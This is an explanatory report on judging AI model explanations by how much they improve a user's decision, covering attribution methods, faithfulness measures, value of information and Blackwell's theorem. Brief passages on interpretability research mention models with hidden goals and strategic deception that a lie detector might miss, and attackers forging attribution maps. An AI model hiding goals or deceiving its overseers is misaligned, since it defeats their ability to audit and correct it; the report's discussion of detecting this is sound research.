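# Judging explanations of AI models by their value to a decision-maker

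## What explanations of models are and how they have been judged

An explanation of an AI model describes, in terms a person can follow, how the model works or why it gave a particular output. The field that develops such explanations is called explainable AI (XAI). Their intended users range from people who have been refused a loan to engineers looking for the cause of a fault in their own model. Researchers have proposed hundreds of methods but have not agreed on how to tell a good explanation from a bad one. Most have judged explanations by their properties, such as how accurately they describe the model. A newer proposal is to measure how much better someone performs a stated task with the explanation than without it.

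A model here is a function that a computer has fitted to past data. It takes facts about one case, called features, and returns a prediction. For a loan application, the features might be income and past late payments, and the prediction a credit score. For a chest X-ray, the features are the brightness values of the pixels, and the prediction might be the probability of a disease. A very simple model needs no separate explanation, since a person can read the whole formula. Lundberg and Lee (2017) make this point in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* and say that a complex model, such as a deep neural network, has to be explained with a second, simpler model that approximates it.

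### Kinds of explanation

A feature attribution scores each feature for its part in the model's output. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) sorted 312 papers that introduced explanation methods at leading conferences between 2014 and 2020, and found that feature attribution was the most common type of explanation. Four attribution methods matter most for this report.

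Gradient saliency scores each pixel of an image by how steeply the model's output changes as that pixel changes. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) applied it to image classifiers and kept only the size of the slope, so its scores have no sign. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced Integrated Gradients, which averages each feature's slope along a straight line from a neutral baseline input, such as a black image, to the actual input. It then multiplies that average by the change in the feature's value from baseline to input. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes many copies of the input with some parts switched off, runs the model on them and fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving more weight to copies close to the original. The formula's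 coefficients are the scores. Lundberg and Lee's SHAP scores a feature by how much the expected prediction changes when the feature's value becomes known, averaged over every order in which the features could become known.

Other methods show the user a whole case instead of a set of scores. A nearest-neighbour example is the most similar known case for which the model makes the same prediction, and a counterfactual example is the most similar case for which it makes a different one. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) consider both, along with LIME and SHAP, as possible aids to a doctor who has a chest X-ray and a model's risk score and must decide whether to order a biopsy.

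### What a user sees: a refused loan

Suppose a lender's model starts every applicant at 50 points. It adds half a point for each thousand dollars of income and subtracts 0.4 points for each percentage point of the applicant's card limit in use and 10 points for each late payment. The lender approves applicants who score 40 or more. One applicant scores 29 and is refused, while the average applicant scores 59. For a linear model like this one, if the features are independent, Lundberg and Lee's SHAP score for a feature is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average.

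| Feature | Applicant | Average | Points per unit | SHAP score | Integrated Gradients, baseline of zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 2 | 0.5 | −10 | −15 | −20 |
| Card limit in use (%) | 65 | 40 | −0.4 | −10 | −26 |
| Income ($ thousand) | 50 | 60 | +0.5 | −5 | +25 |
| Total | | | | −30 | −21 |

The SHAP scores would typically appear on screen as a bar chart with three bars pointing towards refusal. For an X-ray, the user would see a heat map over the image. In an illustration by Ribeiro and colleagues, the inputs are a patient's symptoms, and a doctor sees "sneeze" and "headache" in green as support for a prediction of flu and "no fatigue" in red as evidence against it.

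The last two columns of the table correctly describe the same prediction, but from different baselines. Income counts against this applicant when the baseline is the average applicant, but with a baseline of zero it is the only feature in her favour, and card use overtakes late payments as the main reason for refusal. Gradient saliency would return the size of each feature's points per unit, which is the same for every applicant. The saliency of income would fall a thousandfold if the lender recorded income in dollars instead of thousands of dollars. Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey the whole family in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions of this sort. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

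An example-based explanation of the same refusal would instead describe other applicants. The nearest-neighbour example might be a past applicant whom the lender also refused, with an income of $52,000, 63% of the card limit in use and two late payments. The counterfactual example might be someone with the same income and number of late payments but only 35% of the limit in use, who got 41 points and a loan.

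### The usual criteria

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents the model's behaviour on a particular input. US law requires something close to this from lenders, who must give a refused applicant the principal reasons for the refusal. The official interpretation says the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Researchers usually measure faithfulness by changing the input and observing how the output changes. One measure, infidelity, is the average squared difference between the change in output that the attribution predicts and the actual change. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's score when researchers delete the features that the explanation names, and sufficiency is the drop when they keep only those features.

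These measures can conflict. Suppose a model refuses a loan if either of two warning flags is up, and an applicant has both. An explanation that names one flag gets a perfect score on sufficiency, because that flag alone still produces a refusal. It scores zero on comprehensiveness, because the other flag still produces a refusal when the named one is removed. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that any two of infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. They argue that the general idea of faithfulness leaves open what a reader should take an explanation to assert, so people have to decide this based on how the explanation will be used. If they are right, judging whether an explanation is faithful already depends on its purpose.

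Nauta and colleagues divide robustness into continuity, which requires similar explanations for similar inputs, and consistency, which requires identical explanations for identical inputs. The criterion addresses a real problem, since Sarpong and Commey report that attackers can produce almost any attribution map they like while barely changing the prediction. But robustness alone is easy to achieve, because a method that gave every applicant the same three scores would be perfectly robust.

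A third approach is to set axioms that an attribution method must satisfy. Sundararajan and colleagues took this approach because they could not think of an experiment that separated faults in the attribution method from faults in the model or artefacts of altering the data. One of their axioms, sensitivity, requires that if an input and its baseline differ in a single feature and get different predictions, that feature gets a non-zero score. Plain gradients fail this axiom. Suppose a model's output equals x between 0 and 1 and stays at 1 for larger x. The output rises from 0 at a baseline of x = 0 to 1 at an input of x = 2, but the gradient at x = 2 is zero, so x gets a score of zero. Implementation invariance requires that two models with identical outputs on all inputs get identical attributions. Completeness requires the scores to add up to the difference between the prediction for the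 input and the prediction for the baseline, as they do in both columns of the loan table.

Lundberg and Lee proved that, for a given definition of a feature's absence, only one additive method satisfies their three axioms. There is still no single correct answer. For a model that returns the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first number, while the Shapley method that SHAP is based on splits it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues, who give this example, call the choice between the two results somewhat subjective.

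The last common criterion is what people say about an explanation. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) found that many studies with participants asked little more than "Do you think this is explainable – yes or no?" Others asked people to choose between the new method and an obviously worse one. Many papers report no such responses and offer only a few examples that look sensible to their authors, a practice that *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) criticises. Looking sensible is a poor guide to an explanation's quality, because a faithful explanation of a model that has learned something absurd will look absurd. Nauta and colleagues also point to work in which saliency maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which draws the outlines in a picture without using any model.

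### High marks and an unchanged decision

The SHAP chart for the refused loan does well on all these criteria. If the lender resets any of the three entries to its average, the model's score changes by exactly the amount shown in the chart. One more percentage point of card use lengthens one bar by 0.4 points and does not change the others. The chart satisfies Lundberg and Lee's axioms, and a loan officer may well call its three labelled bars clear.

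Now suppose this officer has to decide whether to overrule the model. She knows that about 75% of applicants with 29 points repay, and that the loan is worth making only if the chance of repayment is at least 90%. Nothing in the chart brings her estimate near 90%, so she refuses the loan, as she would have without the chart.

The applicant instead has to decide what to do next. The longest bar is for late payments, which she cannot undo. If she acts on the second bar and pays her card down to the average of 40%, her score rises by the 10 points shown in the chart to 39, and she is refused again. Paying it down to 37% would have been enough for approval. The counterfactual example would have shown her a level of card use low enough to be approved.

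Shanklin and colleagues describe a case where features interact and the chart ranks the best remedy too low. A short credit history and high card use together add 4 to an applicant's log-odds of default (a scale on which higher means riskier), but neither adds anything without the other. Past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A Shapley-based method splits the joint effect equally, giving 2 each to credit history and card use, so a notice with room for two reasons names delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting card use alone would remove the full 4. If the card figure was an error in the applicant's file, the notice would give her no reason to check it. Shanklin and colleagues do not propose ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone, because that rule also fails when either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty. Fixing only one would then change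 nothing, so both would score zero.

*Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Wernerfelt and colleagues, 2024) examined a model trained on home-equity credit records. Among refused applicants who would receive an explanation, 41.0% could get approved by changing one feature, and 36.8% would have to change two or more at once. The remaining 22.2% could do nothing to get approved, so an explanation that lists features for them to work on can only waste their effort.

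*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) studied the explanations that language models write when a system of rules denies someone's request. When several rules each justify the denial, an explanation can give a true reason, but the person will still be denied after fixing that problem. In six of seven rule systems, taken from computer access control and US benefit eligibility, fixing the problem named in a single correct reason almost never led to approval when several reasons applied. Across 20 language models, checking whether the stated reasons were correct did little better than chance at detecting this failure, so for this use it is a poor substitute for checking whether acting on the explanation would work. A strong model acting as judge did detect the failure when asked that question.

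### The demand for tests on tasks

The call to test explanations on the tasks they are meant for goes back to *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017). Doshi-Velez and Kim complained that evaluation in the field relied on a notion of "you'll know it when you see it". They argued that explanations are necessary when nobody can write down everything a system should do, such as every condition of safe driving, so a person must look for what the formal objective left out. They saw no need for explanations when mistakes have minor consequences or long use has already shown that a system works.

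Doshi-Velez and Kim divided evaluations into three levels. Application-grounded evaluation tests real users on the real task. For example, doctors make diagnoses with and without the explanation, and the researcher counts the errors they catch. They also wanted a comparison with how much a human-written explanation helps. Human-grounded evaluation uses ordinary participants and a simplified task. In forward simulation, participants predict the model's output on a given input. In counterfactual simulation, they say how an input would have to change to produce a different output. This level also includes asking people which of two explanations they prefer. Functionally-grounded evaluation uses a formal proxy instead of people, such as the number of features in the explanation. Faithfulness scores, robustness scores and axioms all belong to this level. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought proxies most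 appropriate after experiments with people had validated the type of model, and they listed as an open problem which proxies suit which real applications.

Nauta and colleagues collect the arguments for using proxies: studies with people are slow and costly, other researchers can rarely replicate them, and participants favour simple explanations close to what they already expect, which penalises methods that reflect the model more truthfully. The last argument is a good objection to ratings, but it is much weaker against studies that measure how well participants perform a task, because a misleading explanation should make them perform worse.

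Few researchers have acted on this demand. Suh and colleagues found 18,254 papers on explainable AI and could confirm a study with people in only 128, or 0.7%. That figure is probably too low, because they read only the 253 papers whose titles or abstracts mentioned such testing. Nauta and colleagues read every paper in a smaller sample and found that one in five included a study with people and one in three offered only anecdotes.

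Guo and colleagues judge an explanation by how much it is expected to improve its user's performance on a stated task. To apply this standard, a researcher has to define the task as a choice among actions whose results depend on something the user does not yet know. In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, a blog post on the paper, Jessica Hullman objects to studies that stop at "upstream" outcomes, such as whether people find an explanation intuitive. She adds that studies that do measure performance often find little gain, and that without knowing how much gain was possible, nobody can tell whether the explanation or the choice of task is to blame.

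An explanation's measured value depends largely on whose task the researcher states. The SHAP chart was worth nothing to the loan officer, but its value to the applicant depends on what she does with her card. Shanklin and colleagues note that Congress also intended refusal notices to discourage discrimination by making lenders give their reasons. An experiment that measured only what applicants do with their notices would miss that benefit, because it comes from a change in the lender's conduct.

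## Turning a use of an explanation into a decision problem

The loan officer who gained nothing from the SHAP chart had a specific decision to make, and so did the applicant. Decision theory describes any such decision with the same five parts, which Guo and colleagues apply to explanations.

- The actions are the options open to the decision-maker. The officer can approve the loan or refuse it.
- The states are the possible facts that determine how well each action turns out. The applicant would either repay or default, and the officer does not know which.
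- The utility u(a, s) is a number for each pair of action and state. Suppose a repaid loan earns the lender 1 unit, a default costs 9 and a refusal brings 0. Approval then pays only if the chance of repayment is at least 90%, which is the officer's threshold.
- The signal is everything the decision-maker sees before acting. Here it is the application, the score and the chart.
- The information model is the joint probability distribution p(v, s) of signals and states. It contains facts such as the 75% repayment rate among applicants with 29 points.

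The applicant sees the same chart but has a different decision problem. Her possible actions are to pay her card down to different levels. The unknown state is the highest level at which the lender would approve her, and her utility is what the loan is worth to her minus the cost of paying down.

### The value of a signal

Imagine an ideal decision-maker who knows the information model. On seeing a signal v, this agent works out the probability of each state by Bayes' rule, p(s | v) = p(v, s) / p(v), and takes the action with the highest expected utility. The agent's average result over all signals is the rational benchmark:

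R_V = E_v[ max_a E(u(a, s) | v) ]

The maximum stands inside the outer average because the agent can choose a different action for each signal. Nobody who sees only the same signal can expect to do better. The rational baseline is the expected utility of the same agent without any signal, who must take one action every time:

R_∅ = max_a E[u(a, s)]

The value of information is R_V − R_∅. It is never negative, because the ideal agent can always ignore the signal. It is positive only if some signal would make the agent do something other than the best fixed action.

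### A biopsy decision in full

In Guo and colleagues' version of the doctor's choice, a biopsy pays 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and no biopsy pays a fixed amount whatever the patient's condition. Let that amount be 0.5. Suppose also that 30% of patients have the disease, and that a radiograph looks suspicious in 80% of diseased patients and 20% of healthy ones. Out of 100 patients, the doctor would on average see the following:

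| Radiograph | Diseased | Healthy | Total | Chance of disease | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 24 | 14 | 38 | 0.63 | Biopsy |
| Clear | 6 | 56 | 62 | 0.10 | No biopsy |
| Not seen | 30 | 70 | 100 | 0.30 | No biopsy |

Without the radiograph, the expected utility is 0.30 with a biopsy and 0.50 without one, so the baseline is 0.50. With the radiograph, the ideal agent orders a biopsy for the 38 patients in 100 whose radiographs are suspicious. The 24 of them who have the disease add one point each, and the 14 who are healthy add nothing. The 62 patients with clear radiographs add half a point each, or 31 points. The total is 55 points for 100 patients, so the benchmark is 0.55 and the value of information is 0.05. A perfect test would reach 0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 0.5 = 0.65, which is 0.15 above the baseline, so the radiograph provides a third of the possible gain.

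The value of 0.05 depends on the decision problem as well as the radiograph. If the payoff for skipping the biopsy were 0.3, the same radiograph would be worth 0.126. If the payoff were 0.7, it would be worth nothing, because the chance of disease is only 0.63 even when the radiograph looks suspicious. A poorer radiograph that looked suspicious in 60% of diseased and 40% of healthy patients would also be worth nothing in the original problem. It would be informative, since a suspicious result would raise the chance of disease from 0.30 to 0.39, but the doctor would still order no biopsies.

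If we add a model that computes a risk score from the radiograph, and a heat map that explains the score, the signal consists of the radiograph, the score and the heat map. By a theorem of David Blackwell's, the heat map adds nothing for the ideal agent, because it is computed from the other two. If the radiograph contains no information beyond "suspicious" or "clear", the highest possible average remains 0.55 with any heat map. Real doctors can average much less. A doctor who ordered biopsies for every suspicious case and half of the clear ones would average 0.425, less than a colleague who never looked at a radiograph.

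Researchers who study explanations took the benchmark and baseline from experiments on charts. In *A rational agent framework for improving visualization experiments*, Hullman recommends calculating both before recruiting participants. Suppose a researcher turned the biopsy problem into an experiment with 20 patients and paid participants a dollar a point. A participant who never looked at the display could expect $10, and one who used it perfectly could expect $11. Two ways of drawing the display could then change expected pay by at most $1, unless one of them misled people. Participants would also have little reason to look at the display. When Hullman and her colleagues applied the method to two award-winning chart studies that she had co-written, they found similarly weak incentives, which had gone unnoticed in the original papers.

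### Debugging, auditing and forward simulation

A doctor's decision fits this form easily. Guo and colleagues also write debugging and auditing as decision problems, and forward simulation fits just as well.

| Use | State | Action | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging | The correct labels of new cases | The repaired model that the developer submits | Share of new cases that the repaired model gets right |
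| Auditing | The hidden bias in a model's training data | The bias that the auditor names | 1 if correct, 0 if not |
| Forward simulation | The model's output on a given input | The output that the person predicts | 1 if they match, 0 if not |

For debugging, a researcher could choose a different utility, such as the number of distinct concepts the developer identifies inside the model. Guo and colleagues consider this valid but find an improvement in the repaired model more convincing, because it shows that the developer's new understanding was useful.

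In forward simulation, the state is a fact about the model, so a participant who correctly predicts the model's wrong diagnosis scores 1. The researcher has to keep the model's output out of the signal, but some explanations reveal it. For example, a participant who knows that the average applicant scores 59 and sees SHAP bars totalling −30 can add them to get this applicant's score, 29, without understanding anything about the lender's model.

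### From actions to beliefs

An action reveals only which side of a threshold the person's belief fell on. A researcher who wants to study beliefs can convert the task into one where the person reports a probability p. The researcher then takes whichever action would be best if p were correct, and the person earns what that action earns:

û(p, s) = u(a*(p), s), where a*(p) is the action with the highest expected utility under p

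Someone who believes q expects to do at least as well by reporting q as by reporting anything else, because reporting q leads to the action that is best under q. This makes û a proper scoring rule for any utility function.

For the biopsy, a report of 0.5 or more earns 1 point if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, while a lower report earns 0.5 either way. A doctor who has seen a suspicious radiograph and puts the probability of disease at 0.63 expects 0.63 points from an honest report and 0.5 from a report of 0.4. But she would also expect 0.63 from a report of 0.99. Under the converted rule, a false report therefore never raises her expected score, but it does not always lower it. A researcher who needs her exact belief has to use a strictly proper rule, under which only reporting the true belief gives the highest expected score. One such rule is the quadratic score 1 − (p − s)²,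 where p is the reported probability and s is 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not.

Asking people for their beliefs as well as their decisions helps show why an explanation failed. In *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, Hullman distinguishes people who do not get the relevant information from an explanation from people who get it but fail to apply it. A doctor who reports a probability of 0.63 after a suspicious radiograph but orders no biopsy has read the radiograph correctly and chosen badly. A doctor who reports 0.4 has misread it, and a clearer display might help her.

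### The calls for pragmatic and actionable interpretability

Hullman wrote that essay in response to a change of direction in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of the field that studies the computations inside neural networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced that their team at Google DeepMind had turned away from fully reverse-engineering networks. The team now starts from a "North Star", a real goal connected with making advanced AI safe. It measures progress on a proxy task, an objective test that researchers can run on today's models.

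Their main evidence is their own work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks that break a model's internal activations into features that people can try to name. For much of 2024, the team judged SAEs by how accurately they reconstructed the activations using few features. Nanda and colleagues say they never knew what a given improvement in that measure meant for anyone using an SAE, and that they learned far more from proxy tasks. Their prediction that a classifier built on SAE features would cope better with unfamiliar data turned out to be mostly false. But SAEs were useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as a hidden goal in a model. The team cut back its SAE research, and doubts it could have made that decision with any confidence from reconstruction scores.

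Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, want the whole field to adopt a similar standard. They call research actionable if its findings guide decisions outside interpretability that people would not otherwise have made. They grade it by how precisely it specifies the action and how well experiments support the action's usefulness. They also want researchers to compare their methods with ordinary alternatives such as prompting or fine-tuning, not only with other interpretability methods. Their definition is close to the condition for a positive value of information, which also requires that a finding change at least one decision.

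Hullman shares the aim but argues that a "concrete task" remains ambiguous until the researcher has fixed the states, actions, signal, scoring rule and information model. Her example is an auditor who uses SAE features to decide whether a model's training data included toxic comments. Suppose the auditor is right 85% of the time. If half of the models in the test had toxic training data, an auditor who never flagged a model would be right 50% of the time, so 85% is a good result. If only one in ten did, never flagging would be right 90% of the time, and the auditor would have done better to ignore the evidence. The result also depends on whether the auditor sees the model's output as well as the features, and on whether missing a model with toxic training data is worse than raising a false alarm.

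Participants need most of this information too. *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2025) examined 39 studies of AI-assisted decisions that claimed to have found biased behaviour. Only 10 had given participants enough information, in at least one condition, for an ideal agent to identify the right decision. In the biopsy problem, suppose the researcher does not tell participants that skipping a biopsy pays 0.5, and one participant assumes it pays 0.05 because missing a disease seems terrible to her. Even a clear radiograph leaves a 10% chance of disease, so given her assumption, she is right to order a biopsy for everyone. Under the researcher's scoring she gets 0.30, well below the baseline, and the researcher reports a bias towards too many biopsies.

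Hullman's argument adds a calculation of the best possible performance on a task, which Nanda and colleagues and Orgad and colleagues leave out. The calculation also helps researchers choose a task, since Hullman advises against any task on which even ideal use of the signal would hardly beat the baseline. But it cannot show that success on the task would carry over to the real goal. Nanda and colleagues warn that a lie detector could score perfectly on a proxy task by catching only explicit admissions, and then miss real strategic deception. Writing out all five parts of that task would make the score easier to interpret but would not prevent this failure. The information model is also hard to specify when auditing real models. Researchers know it when they have planted the fault themselves, but nobody knows how often real models have hidden goals.

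### Purposes other than better decisions

The main objection to this approach is that people want explanations for reasons other than doing better on a task. One reason is contestability, the ability to challenge a decision. *Interpretability in ML*, an online overview of the field, points out that a black box gives people nothing specific to dispute, and cites criticism of COMPAS, a proprietary system that predicts reoffending. Orgad and colleagues note that European data protection law restricts significant automated decisions and requires safeguards, including a right to human intervention.

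A utility function can represent much of this. Suppose 3% of refused loans rest on an error in the applicant's file, an appeal takes the applicant 1 unit of effort, and correcting an error is worth 20. Without reasons, appealing has an expected utility of 0.03 × 20 − 1 = −0.4, so she does not appeal and gets 0. If the notice names the figures that the lender used and she can check them, she appeals only when one is wrong, and her expected utility is 0.03 × 19 = 0.57. This gain is the value of the information in the notice. The benefit of lenders behaving better when they must give reasons can also be represented, but in a different decision problem, where a legislature chooses whether to require notices and the unknown state is how lenders will respond. The calculation leaves out any entitlement to reasons as such. An applicant who already knows that her file is correct gets no value from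 the notice in the appeal problem, yet the law gives her the reasons too.

Respect for the person affected is harder to include in a decision problem. A reader of Jessica Hullman's blog post on the framework argued that subjecting someone to a black box is at least a minor violation of the "respect for persons" that ethics boards require in research on human subjects. The reader imagined an AI counsellor that correctly advises a student against majoring in physics because she would probably regret it. If the counsellor explained that the department mistreats women, she might enrol out of indignation and do worse as measured by regret. Hullman replied that an account of explanations should cover cases where the researcher has misspecified the decision problem. That answers the example, since the student cares about more than regret, and a utility function that included her other values could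 rate her choice as a good one.

The decision problem does not answer the claim that the student is owed an explanation whatever she does with it, because in u(a, s) an explanation affects utility only by changing the action. A researcher could add a bonus for receiving an explanation, but a false explanation that the student believed would earn the same bonus as a true one. A large enough gain in accuracy could also outweigh the bonus and justify withholding the explanation, and someone who regards respect as a duty rejects that trade.

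Discovery raises a different problem, because the researcher may not know what the task is. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) responds to Nanda's call for pragmatism with the story of Galileo's telescope. When Galileo showed the Venetian Senate ships fifty miles away, the senators saw the military use at once and doubled his salary. He then pointed the telescope at the sky, where it had no practical use, and found the moons of Jupiter. A reader objected that Galileo was not idly curious, since he hoped to shed light on the great scientific disputes of his time. Bau agreed and added some of that background.

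A stated question is enough for a decision problem, even when nothing practical depends on the answer. The states are the possible answers, the action is a reported probability, and the utility is a proper scoring rule. The difficulty arises when nobody has thought of the most important answer. In 1609, nobody could have calculated the telescope's value by assigning probabilities to moons they had not imagined. Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, makes a similar case for trying to understand networks completely. Gao compares full understanding to a debugger, which can show a programmer that she has been making wrong assumptions without realising it. Gao also expects such knowledge to carry over better to future models that look very different from today's. A utility function can express that benefit in advance only through a guess about which future decisions the knowledge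 would improve.

Guo and colleagues concede that decision theory may not suit some choices, such as picking a disruptive start-up, where past data may be a poor guide to the future. Nanda and colleagues concede that undirected research may produce the most important breakthroughs, and want some of the field to pursue it. But they think too many researchers prefer it, and advise following curiosity for a fixed period, often about two weeks, and then looking for a proxy task that the findings help with. The researcher may choose the task after seeing the findings, which allows for surprises like Galileo's, but a discovery whose first use is years away would fail the test.

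## Why an ideal reasoner gains nothing from an attribution, and how a limited one can

The heat map in the biopsy problem adds nothing for an ideal agent, and Guo and colleagues prove that the same holds for every decision problem and every explanation that a method computes from the model's input and output. SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and saliency maps are all of this kind. If X stands for the features, Ŷ for the prediction and Z for the explanation, their Proposition 1 reads:

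R_{X∪Ŷ∪Z} = R_{X∪Ŷ}

People can still benefit from an explanation, but only when they fall short of the ideal agent or when the explanation contains information that the features and prediction do not.

### Garbling and Blackwell's theorem

One signal is a garbling of another if someone could produce it from the other without knowing the state. She may drop details, do calculations or add random noise, as long as she follows the same recipe in every state. Formally, W is a garbling of V if there are probabilities Γ(w | v) such that, for every state s,

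p(w | s) = Σ_v Γ(w | v) p(v | s)

In the biopsy problem, the poor radiograph is a garbling of the good one. If a clerk reversed a random third of the good radiograph's readings, diseased patients would get a "suspicious" reading in ⅔ × 80% + ⅓ × 20% = 60% of cases, and healthy patients in ⅔ × 20% + ⅓ × 80% = 40%, the same rates as with the poor radiograph.

David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s that V is worth at least as much as W to an ideal agent in every decision problem if and only if W is a garbling of V. If W is a garbling of V, an agent with V can produce W herself and act as she would have with W, so she does at least as well with V. It is harder to prove that if W is not a garbling of V, W is worth more in some decision problem.

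For most pairs of signals, which one is worth more depends on the utility function. For example, a blood test might be positive in half of diseased patients and never in healthy ones. Neither this test nor the good radiograph is a garbling of the other. If skipping a biopsy has a utility of 0.7, the blood test is worth 0.045 and the radiograph is worth nothing. If skipping has a utility of 0.3, the radiograph is worth 0.126 and the blood test only 0.105. But an explanation computed from the features and prediction can never be worth more than the features and prediction themselves, whatever the utility function.

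### The proof

1. Anyone who has all three signals can throw the explanation away. The pair (X, Ŷ) is therefore a garbling of (X, Ŷ, Z), so R_{X∪Ŷ∪Z} ≥ R_{X∪Ŷ}.
2. An explanation method is a function, Z = E(Ŷ, X). Given x and ŷ, the explanation z has probability 1 if it equals E(ŷ, x) and 0 otherwise, whatever the state. Hence p(x, ŷ, z | s) = 1[z = E(ŷ, x)] · p(x, ŷ | s), where the bracket is 1 if the equation inside it holds and 0 if not. Anyone who has the features and prediction can add the explanation without knowing s, so (X, Ŷ, Z) is also a garbling of (X, Ŷ), and R_{X∪Ŷ} ≥ R_{X∪Ŷ∪Z}.
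3. Since each benchmark is at least as large as the other, they are equal.

LIME samples randomly, so its explanation of the same input can vary. The proof still works, because for a given input the probabilities of the possible explanations do not depend on the state. The model also computes its prediction Ŷ from X, so an ideal agent who sees all the features gains nothing from the prediction either.

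To check this on the biopsy problem, suppose the model gives the same high score to all 38 suspicious radiographs out of 100, and the heat map marks either the heart or the lungs. The table compares two possible maps.

| Heat map on a suspicious radiograph | Diseased | Healthy | Chance of disease | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random map, marks heart | 12 | 7 | 0.63 | Biopsy |
| Random map, marks lungs | 12 | 7 | 0.63 | Biopsy |
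| Map that follows heart size, marks heart | 20 | 4 | 0.83 | Biopsy |
| Map that follows heart size, marks lungs | 4 | 10 | 0.29 | No biopsy |

The random map does not change the best action for anyone, so the average stays at 0.55. The map that follows heart size would spare 14 patients a biopsy. The total for 100 patients would then be 58 points (20 from biopsies, 7 from those 14 patients and 31 from the clear radiographs), an average of 0.58. But such a map is possible only if heart size is visible in the radiograph. An ideal agent would have seen it there and would average 0.58 without the map.

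### When an explanation does contain new information

The second step of the proof fails if, given what the user sees, the probability of an explanation depends on the state. This can happen when the user does not see all of the model's inputs. Suppose the loan officer sees an applicant's score of 29 but not the application. Of 100 applicants with that score, 75 repay. Twenty of the 100 have no late payments, and 19 of those 20 repay. A SHAP score of +5 for late payments identifies these 20, and approving them earns the lender 19 − 9 = 10 units. If the officer could see the applications, she could find the same 20 without the chart.

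Additional knowledge does not make an attribution useful to an ideal reasoner. A doctor who has examined the patient may have a higher benchmark, but she could still compute the heat map from the radiograph and the model's score.

Researchers can hide inputs by accident. Guo and colleagues, for example, group similar images to calculate a benchmark. A heat map computed from the original image may distinguish patients within a group, so even the ideal agent could gain from it. A participant who saw such maps could beat the benchmark.

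An explanation may also draw on other data. A question-answering system can support its answer with a passage from an encyclopedia, which nobody could compute from the question and answer alone. A nearest-neighbour example shows the doctor another patient's radiograph and diagnosis. This adds nothing for the ideal agent, who already knows how often each kind of radiograph goes with disease, but a doctor who does not know those frequencies can learn from it. She could also learn from heat maps, since the model's weights summarise patterns in its training data that she may never have noticed.

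The proposition also fails for many questions about the model itself. In the sparse autoencoder audit for toxic training data, two models may give the same polite reply to a prompt while their internal activations differ. Suppose half the models had toxic training data, and a feature that responds to insults is active in 70% of those and 20% of the others. If all the models give the same polite reply, an auditor who sees only the replies is right half the time. Also seeing whether the feature is active can raise that to 75%. Even SHAP can add information here, because it runs the model on many altered inputs whose outputs the auditor has not seen.

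### Information that is present but hard to use

The ideal agent can do any amount of calculation. Suppose a patient is ill exactly when two measurements, each 0 or 1, differ, and all four combinations are equally common. Someone who can use only one number at a time will be right half the time, whichever measurement she uses. If an explanation reports whether the measurements differ, she will always be right, even though the report is a garbling of the measurements.

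Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, measure gains of this kind. They limit the agent to a set F of prediction rules and define the usable information that X contains about Y as

I_F(X → Y) = H_F(Y) − H_F(Y | X)

H_F(Y | X) is the lowest average penalty that any rule in F can achieve with X, where the penalty is −log of the probability that the rule assigns to the true answer. H_F(Y) is the same quantity without X. The difference is a value of information under a logarithmic scoring rule, for an agent who can use only the rules in F. In the example, each measurement contains 0 bits of usable information and the report contains 1 bit. If F includes every possible rule, the formula gives Shannon's mutual information, which no processing of X can increase. If F is narrower, processing X can increase the usable information, as when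 decrypting a message helps a reader who cannot break the code.

*Why Finite Intelligence Works in an Infinite World* (2026) gives an extreme case. Let X be a random string of n bits, and let f(X) be a scrambled version that is easy to compute from X but, by assumption, infeasible to unscramble. Each string determines the other, so they have the same value to an ideal agent in every decision problem. Suppose a limited agent must say whether a randomly chosen subset of the bits in X contains an odd number of ones. It can answer in roughly n steps if it sees X, but if it sees only f(X) and its computing time grows no faster than a polynomial in n, it can hardly do better than guess.

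Not all information that computation creates is useful. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) uses the example of a pseudorandom generator, a program that expands a short string into a long one that looks random. For an observer with limited computing time, the output contains far more information than the input, but the added information is only randomness. Xu and colleagues assume that their agents can ignore any signal, so usable information is never negative. But a person misled by an explanation can end up worse off than without it.

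### Three limited agents

Guo and colleagues describe three kinds of agent who fall short of the ideal.

The misinformed agent sees only a garbling, or noisy version, of the features. Suppose a doctor can tell suspicious radiographs from clear ones but cannot judge the size of the heart. She averages 0.55. If she gets the map that follows heart size, and knows that an enlarged heart makes disease more likely, she averages 0.58. The explanation helps because it is easier for her to use than the radiograph. According to Guo and colleagues, most explanation methods assume this without stating it, and the assumption can be wrong. If the doctor trusted the random map in the same way, she would order biopsies for only half of the suspicious cases and her average would fall to 0.525.

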